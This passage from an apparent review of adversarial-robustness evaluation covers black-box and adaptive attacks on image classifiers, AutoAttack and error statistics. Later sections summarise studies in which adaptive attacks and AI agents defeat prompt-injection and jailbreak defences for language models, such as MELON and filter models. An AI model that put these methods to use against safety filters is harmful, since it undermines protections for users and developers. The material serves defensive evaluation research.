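| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

The costs are based on the price that the paper quotes for a commercial image classifier, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. The attack in the last row is so expensive because the attacker has to construct a score from labels. Each score takes 50 queries, because the attack submits 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and counts how many receive the desired label.

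### Random search with Square Attack

Square Attack also needs scores, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the procedure. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Choose the width of a square. A fixed schedule makes the squares smaller as the attack proceeds.
2. Place the square at a random position in the image, and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε.
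3. Query the model.
4. Keep the new image if its loss is worse for the model than the best so far. Otherwise discard it.

Each proposal uses one query, from which the attacker learns only whether that square helped. The attack doesn't try changes smaller than ε. In a linear model, this doesn't exclude the worst permitted change, which always moves every input value to its limit.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report that their Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries on ImageNet as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack, when any wrong answer counted as success. They also say that gradient masking doesn't affect it, which is true when the masking leaves the scores informative. But a model that rounds its scores coarsely will return the same score for most proposed changes to the input, so the search can't tell which ones help. Carlini and colleagues warn that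 defences of this kind can stop any attack that relies on scores.

### Searching along the boundary with labels only

If the model returns only a label, a small change to a correctly classified image usually leaves that label unchanged. Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original. It tries random moves and keeps those that leave the image misclassified. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) identifies the rejected moves as wasteful, since each uses a query without bringing the image closer to the original.

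HopSkipJump uses the rejected points too. *PopSkipJump* (2021) sets out its steps:

1. Search by halving along the line between the misclassified image and the original until the label flips. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. At the boundary, query many nearby points in random directions. Add up the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtract those that lead to the right one. The sum points roughly straight into the misclassified region.
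3. Move in that direction, then return to the first step.

The second step resembles NES, except that each query yields one bit (right or wrong) instead of a slope. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack with the same number of queries against several defences for handwritten-digit classifiers.

Labels-only attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error, so the evaluator has to check afterwards whether that change fits within the budget ε. If an attack runs out of queries early, it returns a misclassified image that is too far from the original, and the evaluator counts the model as robust on that input. But these attacks are hard to disable by accident, because a defended model must still output a label even if the defence hides its gradients or flattens its scores.

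### Why the query budget has to be stated

A black-box result is meaningful only alongside the number of queries the attack used. Almost any model looks robust against an attacker with no queries and no substitute model, because that attacker can do little better than guess. Given enough queries, an attacker can break any undefended network.

Ilyas's first experiment shows how much the success rate depends on the query limit. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a limit of about a million queries. The median was 11,550 queries, so with a limit of 10,000, the same attack on the same classifier would have succeeded on fewer than half of the images.

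The choice of attack matters as well as the query budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested eight CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 with up to 20,000 queries per image. One of them, an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, kept 65.5% accuracy under NES, 61.1% under SPSA and 48.6% under NATTACK, which uses its queries to learn a distribution of perturbations that are mostly adversarial. Its accuracy under a white-box attack (PGD without the random start) was 48.3%. An evaluator who had run only NES would have overstated this network's robustness by at least 17 percentage points.

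Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of queries. A curve is better than a single figure because it shows whether the attack had levelled off and whether the ranking of two defences changes as the query budget grows. It also distinguishes a model that falls to zero after 100 queries from one that takes 10,000 to do so. Both end with the same robust accuracy, but the difference matters to a company that can block a suspicious user. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual, so a curve that stops at 1,000 may show only the start of the decline.

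### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack uses a substitute model instead of queries. The attacker trains or downloads the substitute, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

Transfer works when changes that raise the substitute's loss also raise the target's. In the linear example, the target's weights are (2, −1, 1). A substitute with weights (1.8, −0.7, 1.2) has the same signs, so FGSM produces exactly the change it would produce on the target. A substitute with weights (2, 1, 1) has the wrong sign on the second weight. At ε = 0.2, the attack lowers the target's score from 0.6 to 0.2 instead of −0.2, so the answer stays correct. An evaluator who tried only this substitute would wrongly count the input as robust.

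Similar training data, architecture and training method all make it more likely that the two models respond alike. Carlini and colleagues advise using a substitute as close to the target as possible, trained on the same data, and attacking several substitutes at once. Adversarial examples do often transfer between models with different architectures and data, but much less reliably when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a commercial classifier that used a group of ImageNet models as substitutes. Only 18% of its targeted examples transferred. (In cross-validation, the evaluator must also decide which folds may train the substitute.)

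A substitute model can share most of the target's parameters and still produce weak attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested a defence that had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks. The defence cleaned each image with a second network before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and its designers had used that classifier, without the cleaning network, as the substitute. In a replication on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2 colour levels, accuracy was 75% under this transfer attack and 0% under PGD on the whole system.

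A mismatch in training method between the substitute and the target can hide just as much vulnerability. Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained substitute to attack an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which kept 70.3% accuracy. The same network had 0.0% accuracy under the white-box attack and under NES. Judged by the transfer result alone, it would seem about as robust as the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, which kept 70.2% under the same attack from the same substitute.

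### RobustBlack: black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models

The reputations of most black-box attacks come from tests on undefended models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, nine based on transfer and four on queries, against stronger models. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer. They limited Square Attack to 1,000 queries per image.

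The first comparison was between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and the other adversarially. Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against the normally trained network. TREMBA, which uses substitute models to narrow down the changes worth trying and then queries the target, fell from 89.56% on that network to 3.56% on the adversarially trained one. Square Attack was the most successful of the 13 against the adversarially trained network, at about 16%, while AutoAttack, which includes white-box attacks, succeeded on 43.84%.

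The transfer attacks in this comparison used substitute models with ordinary training. Djilani and colleagues then tried robust substitutes. The table gives success rates against three defended targets. BASES is a hybrid attack that combines several substitutes and uses feedback from the target to adjust the weight of each.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | BASES, ordinary substitutes | BASES, with robust substitutes |
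|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Against the undefended ResNet-50, robust substitutes had the opposite effect, cutting BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. This may be because, over 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Training method therefore seems to matter more than architecture here. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of training data, since all the models learned to classify ImageNet. The Swin-L result may also overstate how well BASES works, because one of the robust substitutes was a smaller Swin network from the same research group.

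Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline for systems that people reach only through queries. Their results support this for an attacker with about 1,000 queries and off-the-shelf settings, but don't show what a more patient attacker could do. They call the effect of doubling the query budget negligible, but at the larger perturbation budget of 16/255, doubling the queries raised TREMBA's success against the defended ResNet-50 from 32.67% to 37.79%, so the attack hadn't converged. NIST's remark that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries also doesn't hold for Square Attack against these defended models.

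### From white-box robustness to black-box robustness

AutoAttack beat every black-box attack in the table, as it should according to a simple argument:

1. Whether an altered input is an adversarial example depends on the model and the budget. It doesn't depend on how the attacker found the input.
2. An attacker with the parameters can run a private copy of the model, query it without limit and train any substitute. They can therefore carry out every black-box attack.
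3. So the best white-box attacker finds an adversarial example wherever any black-box attacker does.
4. If the best white-box attacker finds none, no black-box attacker will find one either.

The argument is valid if both attackers face the same system, goal and budget. The private copy has to include everything in the deployed system, such as any image compression before the classifier. If the defence is randomised anew for each query, the white-box attacker knows how the randomisation works but can't predict its next result.

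A model that withstands a particular run of PGD may still be vulnerable to black-box attacks. The best white-box attacker does at least as well as any black-box attacker, because someone with full access to the model can also run black-box attacks. But a run of PGD only follows the model's gradient, and if that gradient is misleading, a method that never uses it may do better.

A black-box attack can also test a white-box evaluation. If it finds adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed, the white-box search was not good enough. Carlini and colleagues call this strong evidence of gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues applied this test to PixelDefend, a defence that adjusts each image to look more like its training data before classifying it. The adjustment requires such a long calculation that gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was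 75% under the strongest attack in the original evaluation, but 10% under SPSA applied to the whole system.

Gradient masking isn't the only reason a black-box attack can lower accuracy more than a white-box attack, so the size of the gap matters. In Dong's tests, a defence called ADP, which trains several networks to make diverse predictions, kept 12.2% accuracy under the white-box attack and 2.4% under NATTACK, a black-box attack. That gap of nearly ten points needs an explanation. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, kept 56.8% and 55.8%, and a gap of one point could mean only that the white-box attack needed more steps or a better loss function.

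*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a looser version of the test. It examines training methods that give extra weight to important images, finds that they tend not to improve accuracy under SPSA, and concludes that they obfuscate gradients. This is weaker evidence of obfuscation than a black-box attack beating a white-box one, because the methods could fail to improve accuracy under SPSA for other reasons.

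The comparison is most informative image by image. Uesato and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and that only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. The two averages alone could have hidden a much larger group of such images. Averages are even harder to compare when the attacks run on different samples. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, Lapid and Sipper, 2024) uses full test sets for white-box attacks but 1,000 random images for black-box attacks, a common way to save computation. At 50% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which can create or hide a small gap.

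A black-box attack's failure to beat PGD is weaker evidence about PGD than its success would be, because both attacks may have missed the same adversarial examples. The 0.2% figure still supports the view that PGD searches adversarially trained networks well.

### The case for black-box tests in their own right

So far black-box attacks have served mainly as a check on white-box ones, but some researchers value them because many real attackers have only query access. Ilyas and colleagues made Google's commercial image classifier label a photograph of skiers as a dog, using a perturbation budget of 10% of the colour range. They succeeded even though the classifier returned a varying number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities. The owner of such a system may find it more useful to know what an attacker can do with a given number of queries than to know its white-box robust accuracy.

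White-box rankings also don't fully predict black-box ones. Among the nine defended models in *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack had its lowest success rate, 25.48%, on a combination of one robust and one ordinary network. But BASES with ordinary substitutes succeeded on 4.77% of images against this combination and on only 1.26% against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network made the combination easier to attack from ordinary substitutes. This doesn't contradict the argument from white-box to black-box robustness, since AutoAttack still succeeded far more often than BASES against both models, but an owner worried about transfer attacks would prefer Swin-L to the combination.

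Randomised defences are the strongest reason to run separate black-box tests. Dong and colleagues tested one that adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. It kept 23.5% accuracy under a white-box attack that averaged gradients over the noise, but 79.7% under NES and 78.7% under SPSA. The noise weakens these query attacks because they rely on very small differences between scores. If scores for identical queries vary by 0.1, an attacker trying to detect a change of 0.001 must average about 10,000 repeats to reduce the noise to that size. An attacker with the parameters can compute the gradient for each random draw directly and needs far fewer repeats.

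That is real protection against an attacker with limited queries, but 79.7% overstates it, because NATTACK cut accuracy to 48.6% with the same limit of 20,000 queries. *PopSkipJump* likewise adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers vary at random. The protection also ends if the parameters leak. A defender can reasonably claim 48.6% accuracy against the query attacks tested, at up to 20,000 queries per image, but the model's robust accuracy is at most 23.5%.

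## Adaptive attacks and the worst case over several attacks

Averaging gradients over a defence's noise is an example of an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence under test.

Adaptivity is separate from access. Access is what the attacker can see of the model, while adaptivity is whether the attacker has built the attack around the defence. An attacker can have either without the other:

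| | Ignores the defence | Designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Ordinary PGD on a model that rounds its inputs | PGD that skips the rounding when computing the gradient |
| Black-box | Adversarial examples from an undefended substitute | Adversarial examples from a substitute with its own copy of the defence |

Ordinary PGD has every parameter of the rounding model and still fails, because the gradient is zero.

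In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. They attacked MELON, a defence for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email. MELON protects agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it works.

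Attacks that aren't tailored to the defence also vary in strength. The weakest reuse adversarial examples made earlier for other models. Running a fixed procedure such as PGD on the defended model is stronger, because the search uses that model's outputs and gradients even though its rules never change.

### Turning several attacks into one number

Evaluators usually run more than one attack and then have to combine the results. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, attack B breaks images 3 to 6, and attack C breaks images 1, 5 and 7. The model's accuracy is 60% under A, 60% under B and 70% under C. There are three obvious ways to summarise this:

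| Summary | Accuracy | The attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the attacks | 63% | Picks one of the three attacks at random |
| Strongest single attack | 60% | Uses whichever attack does best overall, on every image |
| Per-example worst case | 30% | Tries all three on each image and keeps any that works |

The per-example worst case counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Here, only images 8, 9 and 10 do. Writing s_a(x_i) = 1 if image i survives attack a and 0 otherwise, the worst case over n images is

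$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\,s_a(x_i)$$

This has the same form as the definition of robust accuracy, with the minimum inside the average, except that the minimum covers the attacks the evaluator tried instead of every permitted change. The model's true robust accuracy on these ten images is therefore at most 30%, and the other two summaries overstate it by at least 30 points.

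An attacker who has the model's parameters can test all three attacks on a private copy and submit only one that works, so 30% is the right figure for white-box robustness. A black-box attacker who gets one submission per image and can't check it beforehand would fool the model on fewer images.

The evaluator can't work out the worst-case accuracy from the three accuracies alone. If B and C had broken only images that A also broke, it would have been 60%. If the attacks had barely overlapped, it could have been 0%, since their 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 successes were enough to cover all ten images. Evaluators therefore need to record the results for each image.

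Another flaw of the average is that a useless attack improves it. Adding a fourth attack that never succeeds would raise the average from 63% to 72.5% but leave the worst case at 30%.

Averaging across threat models is even harder to justify. Suppose a model keeps 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 70% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The average, 60%, is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the two budgets at random with equal probability. An attacker who can use either kind of change on each example reduces accuracy to 50% or less, and the per-example worst case over both budgets gives the exact figure.

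### DeepSec's replayed attacks and averaged results

DeepSec, a platform published by Ling and colleagues in 2019, reimplemented many attacks and defences so that researchers could compare them under one interface. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that DeepSec's results were badly misleading, partly because it averaged over attacks and threat models. When DeepSec reported 60% robustness, the figure described an adversary who picks a threat model at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 5%), then picks an attack at random, and fails 60% of the time. On CIFAR-10, DeepSec highlighted a form of adversarial training called NAT as having the highest average security, although earlier attacks had shown NAT to be less robust than Mądry's version under every distance measure.

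DeepSec also generated adversarial examples on an undefended model and tried them on each defended one, yet described the test as white-box. Carlini calls the test "non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query, and transfer-only". A white-box attack need not be tailored to the defence's design, but the evaluator still has to run it on the defended model.

Replaying also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DeepSec counted only the adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended model. Against one defence, an attack called LLC succeeded on 39% of 134 examples, while its stronger iterative version succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000. That is about 52 successes for LLC and 163 for the stronger attack, so ranking the attacks by percentage puts them in the wrong order.

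A working attack could not have produced some of DeepSec's numbers. On handwritten digits, for example, the attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Carlini also found faults in all four attacks and the one defence he examined, and noted the lack of error bars. DeepSec concluded that all the defences were more or less effective, although known attacks had already reduced most of them to 0% accuracy. Carlini accepts its results only as a measure of how well adversarial examples transfer.

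### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would no longer have to choose and tune their own attacks. It runs four attacks on the defended model:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.** One run of 100 steps towards any wrong answer.
2. **Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss.** A run of 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong categories with the highest scores.
3. **FAB (fast adaptive boundary).** A white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target categories.
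4. **Square Attack.** One black-box run of 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, so the evaluator supplies only the model, the images and the budget. AutoAttack reports the per-example worst case over the four. Three CIFAR-10 models from their tests show why it needs several attacks (all figures are accuracy in per cent):

| Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Worst case |
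|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |

The first model has no robustness, but averaging its accuracy over the four attacks would give 31%. On the second model, FAB didn't break any images and the black-box attack was the strongest. On the third, worst-case accuracy is almost two percentage points below the accuracy under the strongest single attack, because different attacks broke different images.

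Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers. For all but one model, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and took much more computation.

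Randomised defences need a different scoring rule because, when a classifier gives random answers, enough attempts will break almost any image by luck. For each image, Croce and Hein therefore used the attack that did best on average over five runs. All nine randomised models they tested scored lower than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and say that it isn't the ultimate attack.

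### What a fixed battery misses

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy known from any attack, and lists their accuracy under AutoAttack separately. In April 2026, the top three CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had robust accuracies of 73.71%, 73.10% and 71.59%.

The second-place model, MeanSparse, would have come first under AutoAttack alone, with 75.28% accuracy. MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. Like rounding, this creates flat stretches where the gradient is zero. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with BPDA to get past these flat stretches, accuracy fell to 73.10%, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for at least 218 of the 10,000 test images.

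An error of 2.18 points may sound small, but it is larger than the improvement that MeanSparse seemed to make. The network it modifies is the one in first place. Two other entries on the leaderboard also add a component to an existing robust model, and in all three cases the adapted attack turns an apparent gain into a loss:

| Added component | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, adapted attack |
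|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

These results remove the evidence that the components help. They don't prove that the components do harm, because every figure is an upper estimate and a stronger attack might lower the original models' figures too.

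In the Stable Neural ODE case, the evaluators succeeded by adding a transfer attack to AutoAttack. They ran Auto-PGD on the original model and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the modified one. The attack needs no gradients from the defence, but it is adaptive because the evaluators chose the original model as the substitute based on the defence's design.

The two columns are identical for most models on the leaderboard, and the gap is rarely more than a tenth of a point for ordinary adversarially trained networks. This is encouraging, although AutoAttack may be the only strong attack anyone has tried on many of these models. The large gaps occur in models whose designers added an unusual component.

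### Thirteen image defences in 2020

An evaluator who tries to adapt an attack can still do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. Under the threat model set in each defence's paper, they cut accuracy well below the published figure for all thirteen. Most of the defences added no robustness to the baseline model.

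Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. For each defence they read the paper and the code, guessed where it might be weak, wrote a loss function to exploit the weakness, and revised the attack when it failed. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

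Tramèr and colleagues put much of their work into the loss function. They want it to be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always gives a stronger attack. Suppose a defence rejects any image that its detector flags. A loss that rewards only wrong labels might be highest on flagged images, so the attack would fail even if the search found the maximum. Where a good loss was hard to differentiate, they sometimes maximised it with a black-box method, even though they had the model's parameters.

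AutoAttack could have caught some of these failures. Without any adaptation, it exposed the first two models in the table of AutoAttack results above, both of which use defences from the list of thirteen. The adaptive attack on the second defence reduced accuracy further, to 0.16%, though on a different network. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

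### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in research on language models, where many designers test their defences against a fixed list of known malicious prompts. They call this strictly worse than research on image classifiers was a decade earlier. They studied twelve defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer forbids).

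The study allowed for white-box, score-based and output-only access, and used four kinds of attack. One followed gradients, one trained a second language model by rewarding it for successful prompts, and one repeatedly altered the best prompts found so far. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work.

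| Type of defence | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% against RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| A separate filter model | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
| A hidden check | 95% against MELON |

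The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also uses a hidden check. The attack made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy. On fixed prompts, the attack success rate had been only 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each original paper's test procedure and the procedures differ. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, and left it to later work to measure how much computing power that requires.

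On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, so the search missed attacks that people could find. The human figure is a worst case over hundreds of people, since one success by anyone was enough, so a typical participant may not have beaten the search.

### The case for fixed batteries and the case for adaptive evaluation

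A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same test and requires only modest computation. It also prevents a defence's designers from choosing the attacks themselves. The designers of the thirteen defences of 2020 had run their own adaptive attacks, which failed to expose the weaknesses. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) says that standard attacks such as AutoAttack have "largely resolved" the evaluation problem for image classifiers. It finds no equivalent for language models, where attacks designed by hand for one defence are rare and too laborious to use at scale.

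For adversarially trained image classifiers, recent measurements mostly support this view of AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger pool of attacks that look for the smallest change causing an error. For each image, it keeps the smallest change that any attack found, which gives the worst case for that image at every budget at once. For example, if one attack needs a change of 9/255 and another needs 6/255, the image counts as robust at 5/255 and broken at 8/255.

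Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose batteries from this pool, then tested the batteries on 13 others. With 12,000 passes through the model per image, their batteries matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞, 12 under ℓ2 and all 13 under ℓ1. But the margins were small. AutoAttack scored between 98.29% and 99.65% on the 13 models under ℓ∞, with 100% meaning that an attack equals the best result from the whole pool at every budget. Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from about ten budgets. The pool contains only general-purpose attacks, so the study can't show how much an attack built for a particular defence would add.

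Scionis and colleagues raise a stronger objection to using a single budget. Two models' accuracies can fall at different rates as the budget grows, so their order at 8/255 may not hold at other budgets. Changing the budget moved 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking. A battery can avoid this problem by reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

Whether results can be compared also depends on the software used. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations under equal query limits. On a similar scale to the one above, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Results reported for Auto-PGD in two papers may therefore come from attacks of very different strength.

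The main argument for adaptive evaluation is that a real attacker can study the defence. A designer can also tune a defence to a public set of attacks, deliberately or not, and Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any automated attack as a target. But the result of an adaptive evaluation depends on the evaluator's skill. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under an adaptive attack, the defence may be strong or the evaluator may have missed a better attack. Adaptive attacks also make comparisons less fair. On RobustBench, MeanSparse was tested with an extra attack aimed at its weak point, while the model ranked above it was scored with AutoAttack alone.

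An evaluator can use both a battery of attacks and an adaptive attack. Each gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, so adding the adaptive attack to the battery and taking the per-example worst case can only bring the estimate closer to the true value. The battery's own figure is still useful for comparing models. RobustBench reports both figures in separate columns, and papers on new defences could do the same.

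### Automated adaptive attacks

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to do part of the skilled work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences for image classifiers unaided. The agent receives a defence's paper and code, and has to produce adversarial examples. An earlier version of the paper describes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model reported in the abstract, broke 30% of the real ones. These models date from 2025, so their scores probably understate what agents can do now.

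*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 white-box attacks on language models and had them write better ones. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known parts, and the agents did much worse without the library. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated research should become the "minimum bar" for evaluating defences. The agents developed the algorithm used against Meta-SecAlign on unrelated models, so that result is more evidence of stronger general attacks than of automated adaptation to a defence. In a second experiment, the agents worked directly against the target, a safety filter from OpenAI, and raised the success rate from 48% to 80%.

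Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the adaptation in *AutoDojo*, arguing that attacks with a human in the loop are neither reproducible nor scalable. In their benchmark, a language model writes a prompt injection, is told how many times it worked against the defended agent, suggests why, and writes another. The process runs for six rounds, and the model is never told which defence is in use. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 0.0% with the standard fixed attack to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter.

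The defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE held up. They restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text, and attacks succeeded against them at most 11% of the time, even on the kinds of task where they were most vulnerable. With DRIFT, however, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 18 percentage points. Most of the researchers who built ROPE also helped build *AutoDojo*, so an outside test of ROPE would be more convincing.

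A low score from *AutoDojo* is weak evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and over 90% against Protect AI's filter, compared with 28.0% and 15.4% for *AutoDojo* on GPT-4o-mini. The studies used different underlying models, which may explain part of the gap, but Nasr and colleagues' search also had access to each filter's confidence score. *AutoDojo* did worse than the fixed attack in a few cases, mostly against weak defences, because Ma and colleagues require it to produce something different from the prompts it starts with. Counting a case as a success if either attack worked would prevent that rule from making the defence look stronger.

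The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated was therefore too strong. Automation has made a basic adaptive test easy to run and repeat, so evaluators have much less excuse for relying on fixed prompts. But it hasn't yet replaced skilled evaluators, because the strongest published attacks on several of these defences still come from researchers who chose and tuned the method themselves.

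## How much a result from one train-test split can vary

Even an attack that finds every adversarial example will give a different robust accuracy when something else in the evaluation changes. Chance enters at several points, and each needs its own kind of repeat to reveal its effect:

| What varies | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| The test images | Use the binomial formula below, or test the same model on new images |
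| The training images | Retrain on different images |
| The training seed | Retrain on the same images with a new seed |
| The attack's random choices | Rerun the attack on the same model and images |
| Choices made by looking at the test set | Test the finished model on images that played no part in any choice |

### The test images

Score each test image 1 if the model withstands the attack on it and 0 if not. Let p be the share of 1s among all the images the model might meet. A single score then has mean p. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the squared score also has mean p, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and p:

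$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The error is largest at 50% robust accuracy:

| Test images | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model scores 0% robust accuracy on 100 images, the formula gives an interval of ±0, yet a model with a true robust accuracy of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Pintor and colleagues tested their repaired attacks on 100 images per defence, so a result of 0% there means the true robust accuracy is probably below 3%.

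This interval applies to one fixed model under one fixed attack. It describes how much the result would vary if the evaluator tested the same network on other images from the same source. It doesn't account for differences between networks trained in the same way, or for adversarial examples that the attack missed.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* replaces the last layer of existing robust networks with one that measures how far an image lies from a typical member of each category. On 2,500 CIFAR-10 test images, the robust accuracy of four networks rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points. The 5.6-point gain is too large to attribute to the choice of test images, but the 1.6-point gain, from 71.3% to 72.9%, is less clear because each figure has a margin of error of about ±1.8 points.

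Comparing the two intervals is too pessimistic, though, because both versions of the network were tested on the same images. The uncertainty in the gain depends on how many images only one version classified correctly. A gain of 1.6 points is 40 images out of 2,500. If the new layer fixed 40 errors and introduced none, the standard error of the gain is about √40/2,500, or 0.25 points, and the gain is secure. If it fixed 300 and introduced 260, the standard error is about √560/2,500, or 0.95 points, and the gain could easily be chance. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each image to tell the cases apart.

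The new layer also violates the formula's assumption that the scores are independent. It computes some of its typical members from the batch of images it is classifying, so the label it gives one image can depend on which others are in the batch. Testing the same images in newly shuffled batches would show how much this affects the scores.

### The attack's random choices

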